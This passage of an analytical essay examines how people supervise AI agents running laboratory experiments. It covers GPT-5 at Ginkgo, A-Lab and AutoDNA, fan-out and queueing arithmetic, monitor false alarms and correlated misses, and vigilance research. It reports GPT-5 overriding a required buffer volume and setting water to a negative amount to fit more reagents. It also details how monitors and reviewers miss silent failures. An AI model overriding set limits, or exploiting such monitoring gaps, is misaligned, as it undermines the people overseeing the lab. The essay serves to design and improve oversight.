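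Chen's proposals address Zou's concern only if the person who authorises or pauses the work can recognise a dangerous experiment, and the danger may not be obvious from a list of reagents and temperatures. Turner wants screening before execution, controls on access, and records of who authorised each experiment. He also argues that evaluators should test the complete system, with agents that can act rather than only write text, to see whether the screening catches prohibited work. He cautions that the demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals, and that the AutoDNA paper doesn't establish that a novice could use such a system to do dangerous biology.

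### GPT-5 and the robots at Ginkgo

OpenAI and Ginkgo gave their model much less control over the machines. Its task was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique produces proteins in a mixture that contains the machinery of broken-up cells, so nobody has to grow living cells for each new protein. The test protein was a version of green fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

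OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and cut the cost of the protein by 40%. The technical account by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gives the reduced cost as $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. The campaign lasted six months, and the last three of its six main rounds took two months.

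GPT-5's designs account for only part of the improvement. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when the model gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the rival recipe. At about the same time, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA template and the cell extract. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. The same mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates, probably because the tubes let in more oxygen.

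### Between the design and the robots

For each experiment, GPT-5 wrote a file listing the contents of every well on a plate. A program built with Pydantic, a data validation tool, then checked the file against rules for the plate layout, the controls, the number of replicates, which reagents were in stock and how much of each a well could receive. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail these checks.

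If a design passed and the team selected it, Ginkgo's software converted it into a run, using robot protocols written by Ginkgo's employees. Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write these protocols, so the model could decide what to mix but not how the robots would move, heat or measure it. A program enforces this limit on delegation, which removes whole categories of error that AutoDNA has to catch by simulation. But the laboratory can do only the kinds of experiment for which someone has already written a protocol.

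For the first three rounds, a second language model acting as a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, criticised and scored the designs. The scores had no obvious relation to quality. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs continued to fall in the two rounds without scoring. The critic judged scientific merit, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model can spot hazards. But it is a good reason not to count a second model's approval as a safeguard until someone has measured whether it helps.

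The laboratory also checked the liquids before incubation. A plate reader measured the plates' fluorescence to confirm that they contained the protein standards and the cell extract. If a dispenser had failed to add the extract, the staff could have found out before the 20-hour incubation.

### What Ginkgo's staff did

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as mostly preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. According to their list of contributions, employees also made the cell extract, purified the protein standards, wrote the protocols and the software that connected GPT-5 to the laboratory, and did all the manual experiments. Six people provided remote monitoring support for the cloud laboratory.

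People also fixed problems that the model could notice but not solve. In the first round, GPT-5 criticised the large differences between wells that should have given the same result in its notebook entries. Ginkgo's staff investigated by hand, then diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so that they would dispense accurately. Variation had been above 40% on some early plates, and the typical figure fell to 17%. When GPT-5 asked for new reagents, people decided which ones they could buy.

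OpenAI writes that "human oversight was required for protocol improvements and reagent handling", which is an unusual use of the word "oversight". A technician who adjusts a stock solution is improving the experiment, but she may never see the model's next design. Readers could easily think that people were reviewing GPT-5's decisions, when a program did the routine check.

For the first three rounds, GPT-5 also worked from protein yields without the record of liquid-handling errors or the actual incubation times, both of which a careful supervisor would have wanted it to have. Incubation was supposed to last 20 hours but sometimes took 30 when the laboratory was busy. A mixture could therefore look better or worse than another because of the queue for the machines. The team began supplying these details in the fourth round.

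### Two bad plates, or at least two

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in 2 of the 480 plates from the six main rounds, both after the plates had run. On one plate, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for more reagents, which pushed the total volume above the 20-microlitre limit. The team then added a rule to prevent a repeat. On the other, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well on that plate ended up with only glucose and ribose, and none produced any protein.

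The designs for these two plates were in the correct format and passed every rule in the checking program. A chemist would have immediately rejected a recipe containing only two sugars, and the program could have done so too if someone had added a rule requiring the essential ingredients.

The flaw rate of 0.4% is encouraging, but it should be read as a minimum. It counts only flaws that somebody discovered, in designs that had already passed the checks. A plate with no protein is hard to overlook, but if a smaller mistake had halved the yield in twenty wells, those mixtures would have looked like mediocre recipes and the search would have dropped them. Optimisation tends to hide this kind of error because nobody investigates why a recipe performed poorly.

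Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports a similar case, described by Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI. Given access to new reagents, GPT-5 tried to fit in as many as possible by setting the amount of water to a negative number. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume than specified. This may well be the overfilled plate that Smith and colleagues describe. If so, the two accounts differ on whether anyone noticed the problem before the run.

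A person noticed an impossible instruction from an AI model, and the experiment went ahead with an improvised correction. Running the plates was reasonable when the worst outcome was some wasted reagent. But a laboratory that wants its staff to act as a safeguard has to tell them when to stop a run and who may decide to continue it.

### Why A-Lab raised no alarm

A-Lab makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and baking them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists later disputed results from these runs. The problem was the laboratory's method for judging whether an experiment had succeeded, not a robot malfunction.

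After each synthesis, the laboratory measured the pattern of X-rays scattered by the powder, which depends on its crystal structure. Two machine-learning models identified possible compounds in the powder, and another program confirmed the answer by fitting calculated patterns to the measured one. The target compounds had no experimental patterns, so the software used patterns simulated from predicted structures. Because all of these steps relied on the same X-ray measurement, the last program could confirm a wrong identification if two structures produced nearly the same pattern.

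The laboratory's rule for when to stop working on a compound made such errors harder to find. If the target made up less than half of the product, the laboratory tried another recipe. If it made up more than half, the laboratory recorded a success and moved on. Because only failures received further attention, the laboratory would never have flagged a false success. Human scientists have the same bias, but a chemist who seems to have made a new compound will usually want a second kind of measurement before announcing it.

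Nothing inside the laboratory could have shown whether a compound was new, either. An X-ray pattern can indicate what a powder is, but whether it is new depends on the scientific literature and on the data the software had already been given. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, explains that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake, and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

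In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes. X-ray diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four, so the laboratory may still have made them. Peer reviewers assessed the new analysis, but A-Lab's own team carried it out.

A-Lab ran 355 experiments in those 17 days, about 21 a day, and reviewing every one closely would have been a lot of work. But the published claims rested on only 41 compounds, and the team eventually checked nearly all of them by hand. Doing so before publication would have taken little effort, though the check needed to cover the results that looked good as well as the ones that didn't.

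### A-Lab in 2026

A-Lab now has a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work halts and a graduate student receives an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. During the day, people improve the machines, set the direction of the research and decide what to test next.

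This is a good arrangement for mechanical faults. The student doesn't have to watch an uneventful laboratory for hours, and the system stops when a sample spills. But the alarm responds to events that interrupt the work, and misidentifying a compound doesn't interrupt it, so the alarm would not have woken the student over the disputed results of 2023.

A new furnace may eventually provide better evidence by tracking reactions as they happen. Researchers currently know only what went into the oven and what came out. The sequence of intermediate compounds could help show whether a supposed product is plausible. But the laboratory wants the furnace mainly for predicting and adapting syntheses, so someone would still have to work out how to use its data to check the final claim.

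### What harmless materials leave untested

The Ginkgo and AutoDNA teams worked with a glowing protein and short pieces of DNA, and the A-Lab team chose powders that are stable in air. None of these materials can multiply or infect anyone. Starting with them was responsible, but it limits what we can learn about supervision from the results.

Most of the mistakes were acceptable because people could discover them afterwards. Ginkgo lost a plate of sugar water, and A-Lab had to correct a paper. If an agent makes a toxin by mistake, an audit the next morning may come too late to protect the person who opened the incubator. People may also supervise differently when the stakes are higher. The technicians who ran the plates with the impossible water volume might have stopped a run that involved a pathogen, but nobody can infer that from a case where continuing was harmless.

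The choice of experiment also made errors easier to see, because many biological experiments have no signal as clear as a glowing protein. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* notes that biologists also face written protocols whose intent is ambiguous. An agent might misinterpret an instruction, carry out that interpretation perfectly, and produce data that look normal.

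These demonstrations also don't show how often the system would miss dangerous requests or raise false alarms, because the researchers were asking for legitimate experiments. Its ability to refuse harmful requests matters more as access widens. Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers on 2 March 2026, starting at $39 a run, and its staff can't know every customer's purpose as well as they knew OpenAI's. Laboratories could test part of this safely by designating some harmless sequences or compounds as forbidden, hiding requests for them among ordinary orders, and counting how many reach the robots.

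## The arithmetic of supervising many agents

Nobody could have reviewed every machine step in AutoDNA's DNA-storage run, but a biochemist could probably have kept up with the agents' larger decisions. The number of agents one person can supervise therefore depends mainly on how often each agent needs attention and for how long. Researchers who study robots, drones and industrial plants had formulas for this long before laboratories used AI agents. The formulas are crude, but a laboratory can use them to rule out some unworkable arrangements before building them.

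### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep working effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it for robots from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person then spends getting the robot going again.

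Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

Fan-out also equals neglect time divided by interaction effort, plus one. In a hypothetical laboratory, each agent purifies proteins for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of a scientist's attention. The fan-out is 55 ÷ 5 + 1, or 12. Each agent takes five minutes of the scientist's hour, so 12 agents fill it exactly.

Twelve agents is a maximum, reachable only if the agents need help strictly in turn and the scientist never takes a break. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit the hypothetical laboratory to eight agents.

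Interaction effort also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide this effort into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If the scientist needs two extra minutes to reread an agent's log each time, the fan-out drops from 12 to just under 9. It would probably drop further if the agents ran different assays, because she would have to recall how each assay works as well as its progress.

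Software can judge which agent needs help most, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor measure of need may work worse than taking the robots in turn. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will keep returning to the top of the list even when the best decision is to abandon it.

Neglect time, or how long a person can safely ignore an agent, is hard to measure because an agent can appear to be working when it is failing. A robot can move quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end, and a laboratory agent can pipette air for most of an hour without reporting a problem. Timing how long agents run before they ask for help therefore overestimates neglect time.

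In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had a related problem with simulated robots searching mazes. They first estimated neglect time by putting robots in random places and timing how long they kept going. These estimates were consistently too high because users stepped in early when they saw dead ends coming, and often didn't trust the robots to get around obstacles. Olsen and Wood then measured how long each robot stayed active after a command. When eight people raced to search mazes with 18 robots each, they kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots active, compared with 5.1 of the robots that planned their own routes. With fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1. A fan-out measured on an easy assay could therefore be far too high for a difficult one.

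Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a machine spends waiting for help:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software assisted the operator. Most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed, and only a small part from problems queueing for her attention. With so few participants, the percentages are rough.

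In the hypothetical laboratory, an average wait of five minutes would reduce the fan-out from 12 to 6.5. That figure may be too low if all the waiting is queueing, since a queued agent doesn't use up the scientist's time. An unnoticed problem is worse, because the agent may be ruining samples while it waits.

### Queues

Agents ask for help when they get stuck, and several may get stuck at once. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI work. They treat the reviewing team as a single server and assume that requests arrive at random. The average wait before a review starts is

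Wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time

The load is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. The term c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). It is 0 if all reviews take equally long and 1 for a common random pattern in which most reviews are short and a few are very long.

Suppose that in the invented laboratory requests take five minutes on average and keep the scientist busy 80% of the time. With c² equal to 1, the average wait is 4 × 1 × 5, or 20 minutes, and about 7% of requests would wait more than an hour. Agents wait even though the scientist is free a fifth of the time, because much of her free time comes when no agent needs her. If every request took exactly five minutes, the average wait would be 10 minutes. With c² still at 1, the average wait rises to 45 minutes at 90% load and 95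 minutes at 95%.

A fixed group of agents does somewhat better than this, because an agent that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If the twelve protein-purifying agents work for random lengths of time between requests, and each request takes a random length of time to handle, with the same averages as before, a request waits about 11 minutes on average and about nine agents are working at any moment. With eight agents, the wait falls to just under five minutes and nearly seven are working. Going from eight agents to twelve therefore adds only about two and a half agents' worth of work and more than doubles the wait.

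Waits get longer if requests arrive in bunches. Agents that share an instrument, a bad batch of reagent or, as in AutoDNA, a pipette movement can get stuck at the same time. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula can allow for this with a larger variability term, but a laboratory would first have to know how much its requests bunch.

A scientist with a long queue will be tempted to check faster. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the efficient response to growing congestion is to let more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. But some of the mistakes she misses will later need repair, and those repairs join the same queue.

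The effect can be large. In the invented laboratory, the scientist might cut each review from an average of five minutes to exactly three, but 3% of the requests then come back and take her an hour each. Her average time per request falls slightly, to 4.8 minutes, which would look like an improvement to a manager who tracked only that figure. But the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 44, because each long repair holds up everything behind it.

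More capable agents will not necessarily ask for less of a supervisor's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. An agent with plenty of other work loses little by asking early, because it can carry on while it waits. Giving the agents more independent work can therefore increase the demand on the person, and a question that one agent could have answered itself may delay another's question that only the person can answer.

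*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a limit on each reviewer's load. If requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A laboratory agent can wait for hours before thawing its samples but can't pause in the middle of a timed reaction, so the software should apply the limit before it starts a new experiment.

### Time to harm

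A long wait matters only if something gets worse in the meantime. Oversight can prevent a harm only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to harm

The decision time includes any time the alarm spends in a queue. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) builds a similar condition into a design for controlling software agents. When the software passes a decision to a person, the time she has to respond depends on how long the action can still be undone.

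In a hypothetical example, a reaction starts to overheat and will boil over in two minutes. The temperature probe needs 20 seconds to show a clear rise. The scientist is helping another agent and sees the alarm 30 seconds later, then takes 45 seconds to work out what is wrong. Cooling needs another 60 seconds to bring the reaction under control. The total is 155 seconds, so the flask boils over even though she responded quickly and made the right decision. If the alarm had to wait its turn in the queue at 80% load, the chance that she wouldn't look at it within two minutes would be about 74%.

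An interlock that starts the cooling at a set temperature removes the scientist's 75 seconds and cuts the total to 80 seconds. A stop button that only blocks the agent's next command would not help, because the reaction produces its own heat.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, makes a similar distinction for industrial plants. Manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, they should not build the process. A laboratory could likewise refuse to let an agent run any experiment that meets both conditions.

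An approval gate avoids the race because the dangerous step doesn't begin until a person permits it. A slow answer delays the experiment and may let a sample deteriorate, but it doesn't cause the accident.

A veto period provides much weaker protection, because the action goes ahead if nobody is free to object in time. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In the invented laboratory at 80% load, more than three quarters of such decisions would still be in the queue after 30 seconds.

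A supervisor can also be too late to prevent a slow harm. Suppose the wrong growth medium kills a culture after 48 hours, but the damage becomes visible only after 72. Even if the scientist decides instantly, she will be a day late. A one-hour test of the medium before use would leave her plenty of time to act. The best way to intervene in time is often to detect the problem earlier rather than to respond faster.

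### Rare harmful actions

In most laboratories, nearly all of an agent's actions will be harmless, so even a good monitor's alarms are hard to use. Suppose the agents in the invented laboratory take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It produces an average of 0.95 true alarms and 100 false alarms a day, or about 105 false alarms for each true one.

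The general formula for the share of alarms that are true uses the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful (here 1 in 10,000):

True share = catch rate × base rate ÷ [catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The result here is 0.9%. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the false ones alone take more than eight hours a day. Some changes to the monitor help much more than others:

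| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms a day | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 100 | 105 |
| Catches more harmful actions | 99% | 100 | 101 |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless actions | 95% | 10 | 11 |
| Original, plus an equally good independent check of every alarm | 90% | 1 | 1.1 |

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the reviewer's workload, because such actions are so rare. Lowering the false-alarm rate reduces it a lot. The second check reduces false alarms the most, but it also dismisses some true alarms, so the laboratory would miss a harmful action about every ten days instead of every twenty.

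Another option is to exempt actions that can't do harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that automated rules could handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. If 9,000 of the 10,000 actions only look up information that the instruments already have, exempting them reduces false alarms from 100 a day to 10. The laboratory has to be sure that the exempted actions are harmless, since some measurements use up part of the sample.

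The calculation depends heavily on the base rate of harmful actions, which is the number a laboratory is least likely to know. If harmful actions happened once a year instead of once a day, the original monitor would produce about 38,000 false alarms for each true one. A person who had dismissed that many would find it very hard to take the next alarm seriously.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a budget, some of which is used by each approval request. By the three-hundredth harmless request, she is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a system that asks more often can prevent less harm. The original monitor in the invented laboratory would send her 300 alarms in three days. The results come from a model applied to scored data, not from experiments on people, so they don't show how quickly real reviewers tire.

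If the effect is strong, a laboratory should sometimes choose the monitor that catches less. Suppose one monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but sends so many alarms that the scientist recognises only half of the true ones. Another catches 80% but sends few enough alarms that she recognises 90% of the true ones. Using the first monitor stops 48% of harmful actions, and using the second stops 72%. These percentages are invented too, and the comparison could easily go the other way with a more attentive scientist.

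### Two monitors that miss the same things

A second monitor can also work alongside the first, with either of them able to stop an action. Harm then gets through only if both miss it. If each monitor misses a share q of harmful actions, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

If two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0, a miss by one gives no information about whether the other will miss too, while at a correlation of 1 they always miss the same actions. If each monitor misses 10% of the actions it should catch, both miss 1% at a correlation of 0. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, so the second monitor catches 45% of the first one's misses instead of 90%.

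Two monitors from different companies that never communicate can still make correlated errors, because some mistakes are hard for both to see. In another invented example, 90% of harmful actions are visible in the commands, such as a volume with a misplaced decimal point. The other 10% are physical faults, such as a tip that draws up no liquid. Two language models read the commands and the robot's log. Each misses 3% of the visible mistakes and 73% of the physical faults, which is 10% overall. Even if the models' misses are independent within each group, both models miss 5.4% of all harmful actions, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5.

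Replacing one of the two language models with a pressure sensor in the pipette can catch more harmful actions. Suppose the sensor catches 80% of the physical faults and nothing else. Alone, it would miss 92% of all harmful actions, but together with one language model it would miss only 4.2%, compared with 5.4% for the two language models. When a laboratory chooses a second monitor, how well it catches what the first one misses can therefore matter more than its overall score. A-Lab's identification programs in 2023 all relied on the same X-ray measurement, so they could miss the same errors.

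Letting either monitor stop an action causes more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and their errors are independent, the invented laboratory gets 199 false alarms a day instead of the 100 it would get with one monitor. Requiring both monitors to agree would reduce the number to one, but more harmful actions would be missed. Correlated errors make this arrangement less effective too. If the correlation between the monitors' false alarms is 0.5, about 50 a day remain, because both flag many of the same harmless actions.

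### The work that automation leaves for people

The fan-out formula suggests that each person can supervise more agents as the agents improve, but Bainbridge gives a reason to doubt this. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. As agents improve, a scientist will get fewer routine questions, but the questions she does get will be harder on average.

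Suppose the protein-purifying agents improve and work for 115 minutes between requests instead of 55. They solve the easy problems themselves, and each remaining problem takes the scientist 20 minutes. The fan-out falls from 12 to 6.75, even though each agent asks for help about half as often.

She may also have become worse at solving these problems after a long time watching the machine, even if she was once experienced. Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. The scientists who now supervise laboratory agents mostly learned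 at the bench, so today's arrangements may look safer than they will be in twenty years.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that in plants run by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A scientist woken by an alarm at three in the morning has no such preparation. The five minutes of attention in the fan-out example may be reasonable for a routine question but is probably much too short for an unfamiliar fault.

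Having someone watch continuously does not solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She concludes that automatic alarms are needed for the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Operators who are made to write down the readings can still copy the numbers without taking them in.

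She also asks how a person can supervise a machine that makes better decisions than the person would. A computer may weigh more factors and work faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. That is a poor test if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough. The argument applies well to an agent choosing among thousands of reagent mixtures, where an expert may have no idea which will work best. It is less convincing for gross mistakes, because a chemist could reject GPT-5's sugar-only recipe without being able to design a better one.

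Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. An agent that keeps adding enzyme as a batch weakens will produce normal yields until it can add no more, so the scientist will learn of the problem late. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to detect unusual adjustments and to fail obviously. For a laboratory agent, this could mean an alarm when the amount of enzyme rises steadily, even if every yield is good.

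She recommends that operators keep up their skills through regular practice, either briefly on the real process each shift or on a simulator. Training can't cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so it should teach general strategies for diagnosing problems. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice from ordinary work. A laboratory could follow this advice fairly cheaply by having its supervisors run some experiments by hand each month.

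Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by studies of process plants and aircraft cockpits, so it can't show how fast a biologist loses her skills. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields that depend on technology to identify where the problems persist. Laboratories may have an advantage over power stations because many people who supervise agents also do their own experiments, but laboratories will lose that advantage if the agents take over those experiments too.

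### Measuring the missing numbers

The case reports of laboratory agents give only part of the data needed for these formulas. The long unattended stretch in Liu and colleagues' campaign doesn't show how long the agent could have continued before a mistake went unnoticed, and Smith and colleagues' count of flawed plates covers only one kind of error. No one seems to have published measurements of how many minutes of expert attention each request from a laboratory agent takes, how much requests cluster, or how often agents take harmful actions that nobody discovers. The time to harm also depends on the chemistry or biology of each experiment, so one laboratory's figure may be useless to another.

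Software can easily record some of this, such as when each request arrives and how long the scientist spends on it. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run several coding agents at once, recorded the largest number of agents each person ran and the number they felt comfortable supervising. A laboratory could do the same, but it should not treat the comfortable number as a safe limit, because a supervisor can feel comfortable while missing silent failures.

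To measure misses, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known bad cases into the requests that people review. Another way is to compare reviewers' decisions under a normal workload with those they make when they have time to be careful. In a laboratory, the software would have to keep planted requests from reaching the instruments, even if a reviewer approves them.

Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting the system. Planting a small number of faults should damage trust less if reviewers know that some faults are planted and learn the details afterwards. A hundred planted faults would be enough to estimate a miss rate of 10% to within about six percentage points. Running two monitors on the same hundred faults would also show roughly how much their errors overlap.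 If each monitor misses 10%, they should share about one miss if their errors are independent and five or six if the correlation is 0.5. At one planted fault per working day, the test would take about five months.

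## Experiments on people as monitors

The formulas for supervising many agents mostly rest on the assumption that a person who looks at a problem will notice it. Psychologists have tested this assumption since 1943, when Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Others have since run tests with flight simulators, luggage X-rays and medical images, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups tested people reviewing the work of AI agents. None of these experiments used an agent that runs a laboratory, so applying their results to one takes some judgement.

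### Attention over a long watch

In Mackworth's clock test, people watched a clock hand and responded when it occasionally jumped. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that the tests lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people made mistakes. Psychologists call the decline in performance during such tasks the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and it comes sooner in harder tasks. A scientist watching a robot move liquids all afternoon would perform at her best for only a small part of that time.

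Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people get worse at telling a signal from everything else or just become less willing to respond. The usual measure of how well someone can tell the difference is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a supervisor at first catches 90% of bad transfers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and an hour later catches 80% and wrongly flags 4%. She now misses twice as many, but d′ is still about 2.6. She can distinguish good transfers from bad ones as well as before and has only become more reluctant to raise an alarm.

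*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1970s review that listed more than ten studies in which d′, a measure of how well people distinguish signals from noise, did not fall. The review also listed studies in which d′ fell, including several by either of two researchers who used the same continuous-clock test. The remedy depends on whether d′ falls. A supervisor who can still spot problems but is reluctant to report them may improve if false alarms do less harm, for example because she can pause the robot without spoiling the run. If she can no longer distinguish problems from normal operation, she needs a rest.

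### Machines that are usually right

Another reason to look away from a reliable machine is that checking it rarely turns up a failure. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with people who flew a simulated aircraft while a program monitored its systems. The participants missed more of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but they detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. A scientist who supervises an agent while doing her own experiments has the same disadvantage as the participants who had to fly and monitor at once.

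Psychologists use the term automation complacency for people's failure to monitor automated systems closely enough. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators tend to overtrust systems that fail once in ten million hours. Laboratory agents are far less reliable than that, but a scientist who has seen two hundred good runs may overtrust them too.

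Complacency probably isn't the only reason attention drifts. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, had 16 volunteers supervise automation of varying reliability. They expected people's minds to wander more when the automation was reliable, but found that mind wandering was independent of reliability. The group was small, but the result suggests that a supervisor can lose concentration even with good reason to distrust the agent.

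Lapses do more harm when one person supervises several machines. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, most of the delays came from problems the operator hadn't noticed, so a faster way to give instructions would have done little to reduce them.

### Rare problems

Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to measure how the rarity of targets affects a search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Real targets are often rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, and harmful actions by a laboratory agent could be much rarer than that.

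The same paper distinguishes these searches from the older vigilance tests. Mackworth's signals vanished if nobody noticed them, while an X-ray image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Watching a robot on a live camera is like the clock test, and reviewing a written approval request is like reading an X-ray. Written requests therefore remove the risk of glancing away at the wrong moment, but the reviewer may still stop searching too early because there is usually nothing to find.

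The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect as a shift in how readily people report a target, which d′ separates from their ability to detect it. Rarity doesn't always cause more misses, though. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. Similarly, a chemist might spot a recipe that contains only sugar however rarely one appears, but a dilution that is wrong by a factor of two would be much easier to miss.

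### Checking what an agent has finished

The experiment most similar to monitoring for silent failures in a laboratory used computer code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

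Participants readily identified the failures that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this error. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

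In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those 65 they only did something generic, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they misread it in five of them. A supervisor who opens every log and asks several questions can therefore look diligent without testing what went wrong.

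Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of 43 cases with an unresolved defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, so requiring everyone to spend ten minutes would not necessarily help.

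A visible failure made people more careful, but a single correct task afterward may have been enough to undo that. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Approving what an agent is about to do

At an approval gate, a reviewer has to judge an action before it happens, often with very little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the request looks ordinary, so the reviewer would need to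 know the file's history to see that the user had forbidden sending it. Similarly, a request to dilute tube 7 looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the tube holds the last of a sample.

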